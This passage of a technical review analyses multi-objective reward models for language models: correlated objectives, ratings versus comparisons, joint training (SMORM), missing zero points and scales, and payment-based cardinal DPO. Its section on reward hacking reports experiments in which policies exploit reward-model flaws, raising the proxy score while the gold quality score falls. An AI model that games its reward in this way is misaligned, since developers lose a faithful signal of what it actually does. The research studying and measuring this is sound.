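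| Correlation between the differences | Pairs in which the attributes conflict | Comparisons needed, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10.3 |

Correlation between objectives also makes separate reward models look better than they are. At a correlation of 0.8, a "harmlessness" model that had learned only helpfulness would still rank about 80% of pairs correctly on harmlessness. All its errors would be on pairs where the two objectives conflict, which are the pairs that matter for a trade-off.

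Luo and colleagues correlated the weights that their method assigned to the 100 directions for each test category. Storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity, while scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with storytelling and −0.46 with general chat. Many other correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. These correlations show which categories rely on similar directions in one model. They don't measure how often people who prefer a response for its storytelling also prefer it for its humour.

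Measuring the correlation between two objectives takes several judgements of the same pair. Dai and colleagues collected these, but they report how often annotators agreed with each other, not how often the two objectives favoured the same response. Bai and colleagues provide indirect evidence of a conflict, since a model trained on one objective did worse than chance on the other. That result also shows that models learned different things from the two sets of comparisons. But crowdworkers in the harmlessness task were trying to provoke harmful answers, which produces the kind of prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The correlation could well be positive on everyday requests.

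A low correlation between labels would not establish that two objectives are separate, because noise also lowers it. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Suppose these are the chances that two people give the same answer, their errors are independent, and each response is equally likely to win. Two people's answers would then correlate at only 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. Even if the two objectives were the same, one person's helpfulness choice and another's harmlessness choice would correlate at only about 0.23. When the same person answers both questions, the halo effect can push the correlation up. Researchers could correct for both noise and the halo effect by having several people judge each objective on the same pairs. They could also report each reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in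 which the objectives conflict, because a model that has learned only general quality can't predict both objectives well on those pairs.

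## Do ratings or comparisons train the better reward model, and does joining them help?

Ratings provide a separate score for each objective, which developers would otherwise have to infer from people's choices between responses. But it was long unclear whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models, because public datasets usually came in only one format and differed in prompts, responses and annotators. In 2024, NVIDIA researchers released a dataset in which the same annotators judged the same responses in both formats. Other researchers have since trained single models on both kinds of judgement.

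### Both formats on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added graded comparisons to HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators first rated both responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

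The guidelines ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and a higher priority outweighed a lower one. The strength labels followed the same ranking. Annotators were to use "slightly better" only when two responses didn't differ in instruction following or correctness, and to label a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one. A strength label therefore reflects both which objective differed and how large the difference was. The ratings contain no such trade-off, so a developer can choose how to weight the objectives afterwards.

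For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three labels were more than two points apart, and the 22% that averaged to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

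Most of this increase could come from the filtering itself. If three annotators chose their labels at random, kappa would be 0.83 among the pairs that passed the first filter and 0.86 after the second (an original calculation). The real annotators clearly weren't guessing, since they failed the first filter 10% of the time and random labels would fail it 72% of the time. But the raw kappa of 0.489 is the better measure of how far people agree about strength and direction together.

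The filters improved the training data. The best reward model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 93.7 on RewardBench. Keeping the pairs with widely spread labels lowered the score to 92.7. Averaging all the labels as well, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

### When ratings and choices disagree

The average preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The correlation would probably be lower if separate groups of annotators had given the ratings and the preferences, because these annotators had just rated both responses when they chose between them. They may have wanted their choices to match their ratings, and rating five attributes may also have made them compare more carefully.

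The two formats still disagreed on some pairs. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference for one response. Annotators had no overall preference in 7.4% of pairs, although the ratings differed by at least one point. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take the 45.5% as a sign that comparisons can separate responses that a five-point scale can't.

Part of that figure may be due to the procedure. The researchers kept only the three most similar labels, so chance agreement looks like a consistent preference. If annotators see no difference, cannot declare a tie and pick one response at random as "slightly better", three of them will all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if everything else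 was equal, which produces agreement even when the responses are equally good.

Training results are better evidence that the comparisons add information. The researchers converted the helpfulness ratings into comparisons and trained a policy on them with DPO, then trained another on the direct comparisons. The figures below are win rates against older GPT-4 models, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena Hard |
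|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on converted ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |

The 7.8-point difference on AlpacaEval is about 3.6 times its standard error and is consistent with the earlier crowdsourcing experiments, in which converted ratings were usually noisier than direct choices. However, neither set of comparisons improved the policy on Arena Hard. The AlpacaEval result shows that direct comparisons are better than converted ratings for a method that needs comparisons, but it does not show that ratings are worse when developers train on them as ratings.

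Survey researchers have found similar differences between the formats. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Alwin and Krosnick, in which rankings and ratings of people's values gave similar overall results but captured different aspects of their preferences. In a study from 2000, McCarty and Shrum found that forced ranking separated people's values more clearly than ratings did.

The written justifications give some idea of what influenced the annotators' choices. A language model classified 77.5% of the justifications as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. An equal-weight average of the five ratings would therefore give complexity far more influence than annotators seem to have given it. But how often annotators mention an attribute is only a rough guide to its weight, and the justifications don't show whether they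 liked or disliked verbosity.

### Which format trained the better model

With ratings, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by minimising the squared error. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench when trained on helpfulness alone and 92.4 when trained on all five attributes. For comparisons they used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and the margin and scaled losses, which use preference strength. They trained each version once from the original language model and once from the helpfulness model:

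| Loss for comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons alone differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. Scores at this level have a standard error of about half a point, so neither format did clearly better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded, including preference strength.

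Starting from the rating model improved all three comparison models by 1.0 to 1.5 points. It is less certain that comparisons improve the rating model, which scored 93.0 on its own. Further training on comparisons lowered that score slightly with the plain loss, left it unchanged with the margin loss and raised it by 0.7 points with the scaled loss. When the researchers replaced the direct comparisons with ratings converted into comparisons, the scaled loss gave only 92.9, which suggests that the direct comparisons added information that the ratings lacked.

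The order of training also mattered. A model trained on comparisons first and helpfulness ratings second scored 92.2, less than one trained on ratings alone. The researchers think the difference in scale explains this. Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded, and those of their final model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. A model that starts with such scores makes very large errors when it must predict ratings between 0 and 4.

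The researchers also reported each model's best RewardBench score among several saved versions, and they used RewardBench to search for the weights of the five attributes. Even with this tuning, the five-attribute model did worse than the helpfulness model. After submission, they learned that 42 of their prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Removing these lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3, only 0.3 points above the original rating model.

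These results are from 2024, and all the scores are above 90, a range in which RewardBench has since become a poor guide to policy quality. They are also weak evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers excluded unsafe content from HelpSteer2. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains human preferences across diverse tasks and languages.

The choice between formats also depends on how developers will use the scores. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard every response below 3. The final comparison model's scores are useful only for comparing responses to the same prompt. On RewardBench, a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one.

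### Scores from ratings, weights from comparisons

ArmoRM combines the formats differently, using ratings to train its 19 scores and comparisons to train its gating network. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on comparisons. They kept its internal features fixed and fitted a new linear layer to predict the ratings, which avoided the problem of starting with scores on the wrong scale.

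The ratings came from datasets with different scales, such as 0 to 4 and 1 to 10, and the researchers converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1. A safe response received a 1 and an unsafe one a 0. This made the difference between safe and unsafe as large as the difference between the worst and best helpfulness ratings, though no annotator had compared the two differences. The gating network can compensate by changing the weights, but it learns them from overall choices, which brings in the difficulties of inferring weights described in the previous section.

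ArmoRM has separate objectives for helpfulness in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and helpfulness in UltraFeedback. About 200 people in the United States rated the first, while GPT-4 rated the second using different instructions. Keeping them separate avoids assuming that a 3 from one judge equals a 3 from another, but it also means that some of the 19 objectives differ more in who judged them than in what they measure.

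On a version of RewardBench that included some older test sets, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the comparison model that supplied its features. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The researchers attribute the improvement to the ratings and the gating network. But ArmoRM also learned from additional data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset on step-by-step mathematics, which could explain much of the gain in reasoning. The researchers report no version with fixed weights, so the gating network's contribution is unknown.

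### Training on both at once

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) introduces SMORM, a method that trains on ratings and comparisons at the same time. Comparisons are plentiful, but careful ratings on several attributes are scarce, and SMORM is designed to address this. A developer could instead train two reward models and average their scores, but this doubles the computation, and a weak rating model can make the averaged scores less reliable.

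SMORM has one language model with two linear output layers, called heads. The comparison head produces one score and the attribute head produces $K$ scores. Both use the same features $\phi_\theta(x,y)$, and training minimises the sum of the two usual losses:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top\phi_\theta(x,y_w) - w^\top\phi_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\Big[\big\lVert V^\top\phi_\theta(x,y) - s\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

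Here $w$ and $V$ are the weights of the comparison head and the attribute head. $D_S$ contains comparisons, and $D_M$ contains responses, each with a list of ratings $s$. The two datasets can have different prompts and responses. Each dataset trains its own head, but both change the shared features, so each head can benefit from the other's data. After training, developers can use the comparison score, the average attribute score or the average of both.

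Zhang and colleagues trained two base models on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, and on ratings from HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Base model and data | Attributes only | Attribute head of SMORM | Comparisons only | Comparison head of SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
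| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 79.8 |

Both heads improved in all four rows. The largest gain, from 66.0 to 79.9, came almost entirely from two categories. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 94.4% on ordinary chat and from 54.3% to 83.6% on safety, but by less than 2 points on difficult chat and reasoning. Since HelpSteer2 has no unsafe content, a model can't learn much from its ratings about when to refuse. The comparisons may have provided that information, in which case the gain came from wider coverage rather than from the comparison format.

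To test the method without new judgements, the researchers converted ratings into comparisons and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both. The attribute head's score rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. This suggests that the joint loss can help even when the comparisons contain no new information. But guessing would score 50, so the scores rose only from about chance to slightly above it.

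Zhang and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0, against 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings. The smaller model used a gating network like ArmoRM's, fitted to the comparisons. With an equal-weight average of the attributes instead, the same base model and data gave 79.9, so about 9 points depend on the gating network. Zhang and colleagues don't report what a gating network would add to attributes trained alone. The larger model was also older. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same five attributes, it scored 92.4.

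### Does the attribute head still measure attributes?

RewardBench tests whether the average of the attribute head's five outputs predicts overall preference. A head that copied the comparison score into all five outputs could do well on that test, although it would be useless for trading one objective against another. A better test would measure how accurately each output predicts ratings of its attribute on new responses, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

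They do report some relevant measurements on RM-Bench. In its easy pairs the correct response is detailed and the incorrect one concise, and in its hard pairs it is the other way round. The table shows the average score of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one, after normalisation:

| Attribute | Easy, attributes only | Easy, SMORM | Hard, attributes only | Hard, SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
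| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

With joint training, the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence are higher for the correct response in both kinds of pair. The complexity score still depends on the style of the response, so the five outputs haven't become identical. Verbosity should be higher for the detailed response, but SMORM scores it lower in both kinds of pair. Either the researchers reversed the sign of verbosity before making the table, or this output no longer measures verbosity.

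Zhang and colleagues also compared nine public reward models on RM-Bench. The two multi-objective models, ArmoRM and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, averaged 82% on easy pairs and 53% on hard ones. The seven they class as single-objective averaged 85% and 49%. They emphasise the multi-objective models' lower accuracy on easy pairs, but a model that simply scored detailed responses higher would do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. The multi-objective models may therefore depend less on style. The models differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings.

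### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem relates the comparison score $r(x,y)$ to the average of the $K$ attribute scores, written $\bar a(x,y)$. Under certain assumptions, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that for every response

$$\bar a(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

A response with a high comparison score therefore can't have an extremely low attribute average. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why policies trained with the comparison head alone did about as well as those trained with both heads.

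By the formulas in the proof, $c$ is the average lead of chosen over rejected responses in attribute average, divided by their average lead in comparison score, both measured across the comparison data. If chosen responses lead by 0.3 points in attribute average and by 1 point in comparison score, $c$ is 0.3. The theorem assumes the lead in attribute average isn't negative, which is what the researchers mean by a positive correlation between attributes and preferences.

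They consider this assumption natural because better responses tend to be better on most attributes. That is plausible for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but less so for objectives that conflict. In the wasp example, response A scored 4 points higher than B on helpfulness and 6 points lower on harmlessness. If annotators typically choose the response like A in such pairs, the chosen responses have a lower attribute average than the rejected ones, and the assumption fails. In that case, the proof sets $c$ to zero, so a high comparison score guarantees nothing about the attributes.

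If annotators typically choose the response like B, the assumption holds, but the chosen responses are less helpful. The theorem applies only to the average, where a gain in harmlessness can offset a loss in helpfulness. Developers can check for this by calculating the lead for each attribute on their own comparisons. Even the total can be negative, as it is for the hard pairs in the table, where the five differences add up to −0.21 when the attributes are trained alone.

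The guarantee is also weak even when the assumption holds. Suppose $c = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and two responses have comparison scores of 3 and 1. Their attribute averages must be at least −0.1 and −0.7, but they could be 0 and 2, which reverses the order. If both kinds of score lie between −5 and 5, then with the same $c$ the inequality always holds when $\varepsilon$ is 6.5 or more. The researchers don't report how large $\varepsilon$ is for their models. The proof also takes the features as given, so it doesn't show that joint training creates the connection between the two scores.

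The second theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives each head a lower squared error than training it alone. Every rating and comparison adds Fisher information about the shared parameters, which makes their estimates less variable. The proof assumes that one setting of the shared parameters is right for both heads and that training finds it without bias. A small model may have to compromise between the two tasks, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error.

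Conflict between objectives is less of a problem for this theorem than for the first. The proof uses positive correlation, but the term it relies on is squared, so an attribute that always opposes the overall preference would be just as informative. In practice, the balance between the losses matters. When the researchers multiplied the rating loss by 0.01, the attribute head did slightly worse than a model trained on attributes alone. At 10, the comparison head did slightly worse than a model trained on comparisons alone. Both heads beat their baselines at the two values in between, 0.1 and 1.

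### Tests of reward hacking

Reward hacking is a policy's exploitation of flaws in its reward model. Zhang and colleagues expected attribute ratings to make this harder because a policy would have to do well on every attribute. Averaging the ratings doesn't require that, since a large gain on one attribute can outweigh a loss on another. But a flaw that raises one score may not raise the others.

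They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained the reward models under test on top of Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B, and used them to improve a Gemma 2B policy, both with PPO and by picking the best of up to 405 responses. If the tested model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting flaws in the tested model. In one setting, the tested models learned from 20,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the policy's prompts. In a harder setting, they learned from a different dataset, Skywork80K. The attribute ratings always came from HelpSteer2.

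In the first setting, when PPO used an ordinary comparison model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the comparison model's own score kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout. SMORM again did best in the harder setting, with Gemma 2B as the reward model. The average of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, worked better than the older methods during PPO. But it was worse than the comparison model alone at picking the best response, apparently because the attribute model was weak.

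With Mistral 7B as the reward model in the harder setting, the ordinary comparison model showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM still achieved higher gold scores. A stronger base model may therefore solve part of the problem without any ratings. The PPO runs also used no KL penalty, which makes reward hacking more likely than in ordinary training. The results show that SMORM resists reward hacking without the penalty, but not how much it would help a developer who already uses one.

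The gold model is another reward model that gives one overall score, so its score can't show whether a policy sacrifices one objective for another. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared responses to 500 prompts, also judging them overall. When the reward models were trained on 40,000 comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with SMORM to the one trained with an ordinary comparison model 75.7% of the time.

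They also tracked the five attributes during PPO. With the ordinary comparison model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM, all five rose. That fits their explanation. But the scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, so a policy trained with SMORM could have learned to exploit errors that SMORM's two heads share. Human ratings of the final responses, including their harmlessness, would be a stronger test.

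### Language models as judges

Human ratings on several attributes are expensive, so some developers have a language model rate responses instead. They write a rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions, and the model grades each response against it. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings this way. Developers can train a reward model on the grades or use them directly as rewards. A rubric can keep objectives separate, but someone still has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

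Zhang and colleagues argue that careful human ratings are worth more than a larger number of ratings from GPT models, but their results are mixed. Trained on attributes alone, Gemma 2B scored 55.8 on RewardBench with 20,000 human-rated responses from HelpSteer2 and 50.6 with 240,000 GPT-4-rated responses from UltraFeedback. Mistral 7B scored higher with GPT-4's ratings (76.3) than with the human ratings (66.0).

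Benchmarks can favour models that learned from an AI judge. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4 judgements, on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had decided the correct answer, but the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points ahead where GPT-4 had decided it.

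Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to justify its judgement before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version that only named the better response scored 90.0. The model had only about 6,600 training examples, and annotators had written the explanations in them without a fixed structure. The researchers caution that more data or more structured explanations could change the result. Such a model also generates hundreds of tokens per judgement, whereas an ordinary reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token.

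## What do comparisons leave undetermined about trade-offs?

More comparisons make a reward model's scores more precise, but no number of comparisons can determine everything a trade-off depends on. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Even if annotators chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes and developers collected unlimited comparisons for each objective, two features of the scores would not be identified. One is the zero point, which separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. The other is the scale, which determines how much a point on one objective is worth in points on another.

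### The missing zero point

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A developer could therefore add any number to the helpfulness scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different number for the next prompt, without changing the probability of any comparison's outcome.

Take responses A and B from the wasp example, with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of 9 and 2 for A, and 5 and 8 for B. Lowering both helpfulness scores by 5 fits the comparisons equally well, but it changes the result of some rules:

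| Rule | Original scores | Helpfulness lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest equal-weight sum | B wins, 6.5 to 5.5 | B wins, 4 to 3 |
| Highest score on the worse objective | B wins, 5 to 2 | A wins, 2 to 0 |
| Helpfulness of at least 3 | both pass | only A passes |

The shift doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses to a prompt, because it changes every response's total by the same amount. Training with a KL penalty is unaffected for the same reason. However, the shift can change the result of a rule that looks at the worst objective, and a threshold such as "harm below 0" could stand for a different level of danger on every prompt. Safe RLHF solves the threshold problem with its safe and unsafe labels, which put the border at 0.

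Another solution is to measure every score from a reference response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good on an objective if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_i^{\text{ref}}))$. A constant added to all scores for a prompt now cancels, because it moves the reference too. For $K$ objectives they train the policy on

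$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

If the judgements on different objectives are independent, this is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two objectives, and another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. For both responses, the raw scores sum to 4.39 more than the reference scores. But the first response has an 81% chance of being good on both objectives and the second has a 45% chance, so the new reward is higher for the first.

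The developer still has to choose the references, and that choice affects the trade-off. If the reference on the first objective were 3 points worse, the two probabilities would be 90% and 93%, and the second response would win. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses.

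They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's comparisons and found that the new reward improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than a sum of raw scores did, at every strength of KL penalty. One of their evaluations used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and counted a response as a win if its score passed a high threshold. This test favours the new reward, which was designed to achieve something similar.

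### Learned zero points

A reward model may still estimate a quantity roughly correctly when the data don't identify it, because one network scores all the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* with six reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. They scored the responses in a HelpSteer test set with each model and kept the best-scoring 30% across all prompts. The kept responses had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

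They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This removed most of the prompt's offset without changing the order of responses within each prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the comparison models and by 0.07 to 0.15 for the rating models. The comparison models' offsets therefore carried information, even though the Bradley-Terry loss never constrained them.

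Ratings supply this information more directly. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on ratings, with and without the part of the loss that ties a prompt's average score to its average rating. Leaving that part out raised accuracy within prompts from 75.3% to 76.1%, but the responses the model selected across prompts were 0.12 points less helpful. Both experiments concern helpfulness. They give little reason to trust a threshold on a harmlessness score learned from comparisons alone.

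### Scores in units of consistency

A Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how consistently annotators choose one over the other. But annotators can be split either because the responses are about equally good or because a real difference is hard to see.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses this as a product. Leaving out biases such as a preference for the response shown first, the log-odds of a choice are

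$$\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = c\,\Delta^*$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference an annotator would find after careful thought, and $c$ is how consistently annotators detect such differences. Comparisons identify only the product. With one objective and the same $c$ for every pair, this is harmless for ranking, since it multiplies all scores by the same number. With several objectives, each can have its own $c$.

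Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 point on helpfulness and worse by 1 point on safety, and the developer values a point on either equally. Annotators judge helpfulness three times as consistently as safety:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference, A minus B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Consistency | 3 | 1 | |
| Learned difference | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Share of comparisons that A wins | 95% | 27% | |

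The responses should tie, but the learned scores put A ahead by 2 points. A would stay ahead even if it were truly worse on safety by 2 points. The developer could correct the error by giving safety three times the weight of helpfulness, but can't tell from the comparisons that this is necessary. The win rates would be the same if annotators were equally consistent on both objectives and A really were better by 3 points on helpfulness, in which case equal weights would be right.

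The error probably tends to favour objectives that are easy to judge. Xing notes that annotators can check fluency, length and format at a glance, whereas a subtle safety problem may take long thought to notice. In a dataset of perceptual judgements, consistency varied sixfold between people, which shows that large differences can occur but not that they occur between objectives.

Safe RLHF reports agreement rates of 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. If all pairs had equally large gaps, these rates would correspond to learned differences of 1.44 and 1.31, a ratio of only 1.1 (an original calculation). But agreement rates have the same ambiguity as the scores, because annotators could be much less consistent on safety and still agree almost as often if the responses differed more in safety.

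When annotators are more consistent on some pairs than on others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even on a single objective. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators prefer A to B 52% of the time, B to C 88% of the time and A to C 62% of the time, because the flaw in C is obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of comparisons per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first because B wins most often in total. Xing proves that such reversals can occur and that more data don't remove them.

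Developers sometimes rescale each objective's scores to have the same spread. In the example, this would restore the tie if helpfulness and safety truly vary equally across responses, but if helpfulness varies three times as much, rescaling would erase a real difference.

A better remedy is to have annotators also choose the better response overall, so that a developer can fit the weights to those choices. In the example, the fitted weight on safety would be three times the weight on helpfulness, which cancels the difference in consistency. This works only if the annotators' overall choices reflect the trade-off the developer wants. It also doesn't determine how much one prompt matters compared with another.

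### An impossibility theorem

Training forces trade-offs between prompts as well as between objectives. A policy has limited capacity, and training penalizes it for drifting from its reference model, so it can't improve every answer at once. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be noise, but others are probably trade-offs.

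Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always choose the best available model. "Always" covers every set of available models and every preference a developer could have between models. The proof needs only two models, which answer identically except on two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt, perhaps because it corrects dangerous medical advice, and Model 2 is better on the second, perhaps because it words a letter more gracefully. Now imagine two developers:

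| | Value of the better answer on prompt 1 | Value of the better answer on prompt 2 | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

The two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their comparisons are identical. An algorithm given only the comparisons must return the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two datasets remain identical at any size.

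The same argument applies to objectives. If Model 1 is more helpful and Model 2 is more harmless, the developers can differ in how much they value each objective and still give identical comparisons for each one. The theorem shows that every algorithm will choose badly for some possible developer, but not how often this will happen.

A related result in the paper is that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt never changes which model has the higher average reward, so the missing zero point doesn't affect this comparison. Multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 10 can change which model scores higher, so a developer needs a common scale across prompts to compare models by average reward.

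### Strength from choice frequencies

The proof assumes, however, that annotators never make errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model they do, and they make fewer when the difference in reward between two answers is large. Annotators who shared the first developer's values would choose the better answer 99.995% of the time on prompt 1 and 73% of the time on prompt 2. These figures would be reversed for the second developer, so enough repeated comparisons would distinguish the two developers' values.

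The theorem therefore doesn't refute the Bradley-Terry approach. The disagreement is about whether error rates measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum argue that they don't, and their objection is strong because a difference can be easy to see without being important. Annotators would reject an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley-Terry model would learn reward gaps of similar size for the two.

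Even where error rates reflect importance, comparisons measure large differences poorly, because annotators hardly ever choose a much worse response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing responses of similar quality.

Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody can observe how often one response would beat the other. This objection is less decisive, because a reward model shares parameters across pairs and can learn from thousands of similar ones. How well it recovers the strength of a preference then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

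Their statistical evidence is weaker. They asked people how much they would pay for the better response and found that the amounts, across pairs, cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would. They take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry, but the model assumes logistic noise only in judgements of a given pair. The distribution of differences across a dataset depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

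### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for amounts in money, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 need not be worth five times a rating of 1. A labeller chooses the better of two responses and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. If the payment is $v$, the reward model should learn a difference of $v$, and training minimises the squared error. Their version of DPO, called cardinal DPO, does the same with the rewards that the policy implies:

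$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cardinal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - v\right)^2\right]$$

In one pair from the data, the chosen response listed common data structures and the rejected one was only a spreadsheet error message. The labeller's payment was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" and the payment was 0.13. At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes the responses apart equally hard in both pairs, while cardinal DPO pushes 49 times as hard in the first pair as in the second. Cardinal DPO stops pushing once the gap between the responses matches the payment. Because it uses squared error, exaggerated payments also have a large influence.

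The method always finds the best available model when it has payments for every pair of responses. The proof assumes that the payments are accurate and that a dollar is worth the same to the labeller whatever the response.

The researchers collected stated payments for over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, and from Anthropic's comparisons. Labellers estimated that stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing. On held-out pairs, the rewards implied by cardinal DPO predicted the payments with 56% less squared error than those implied by ordinary DPO, partly because only cardinal DPO was trained to predict payments.

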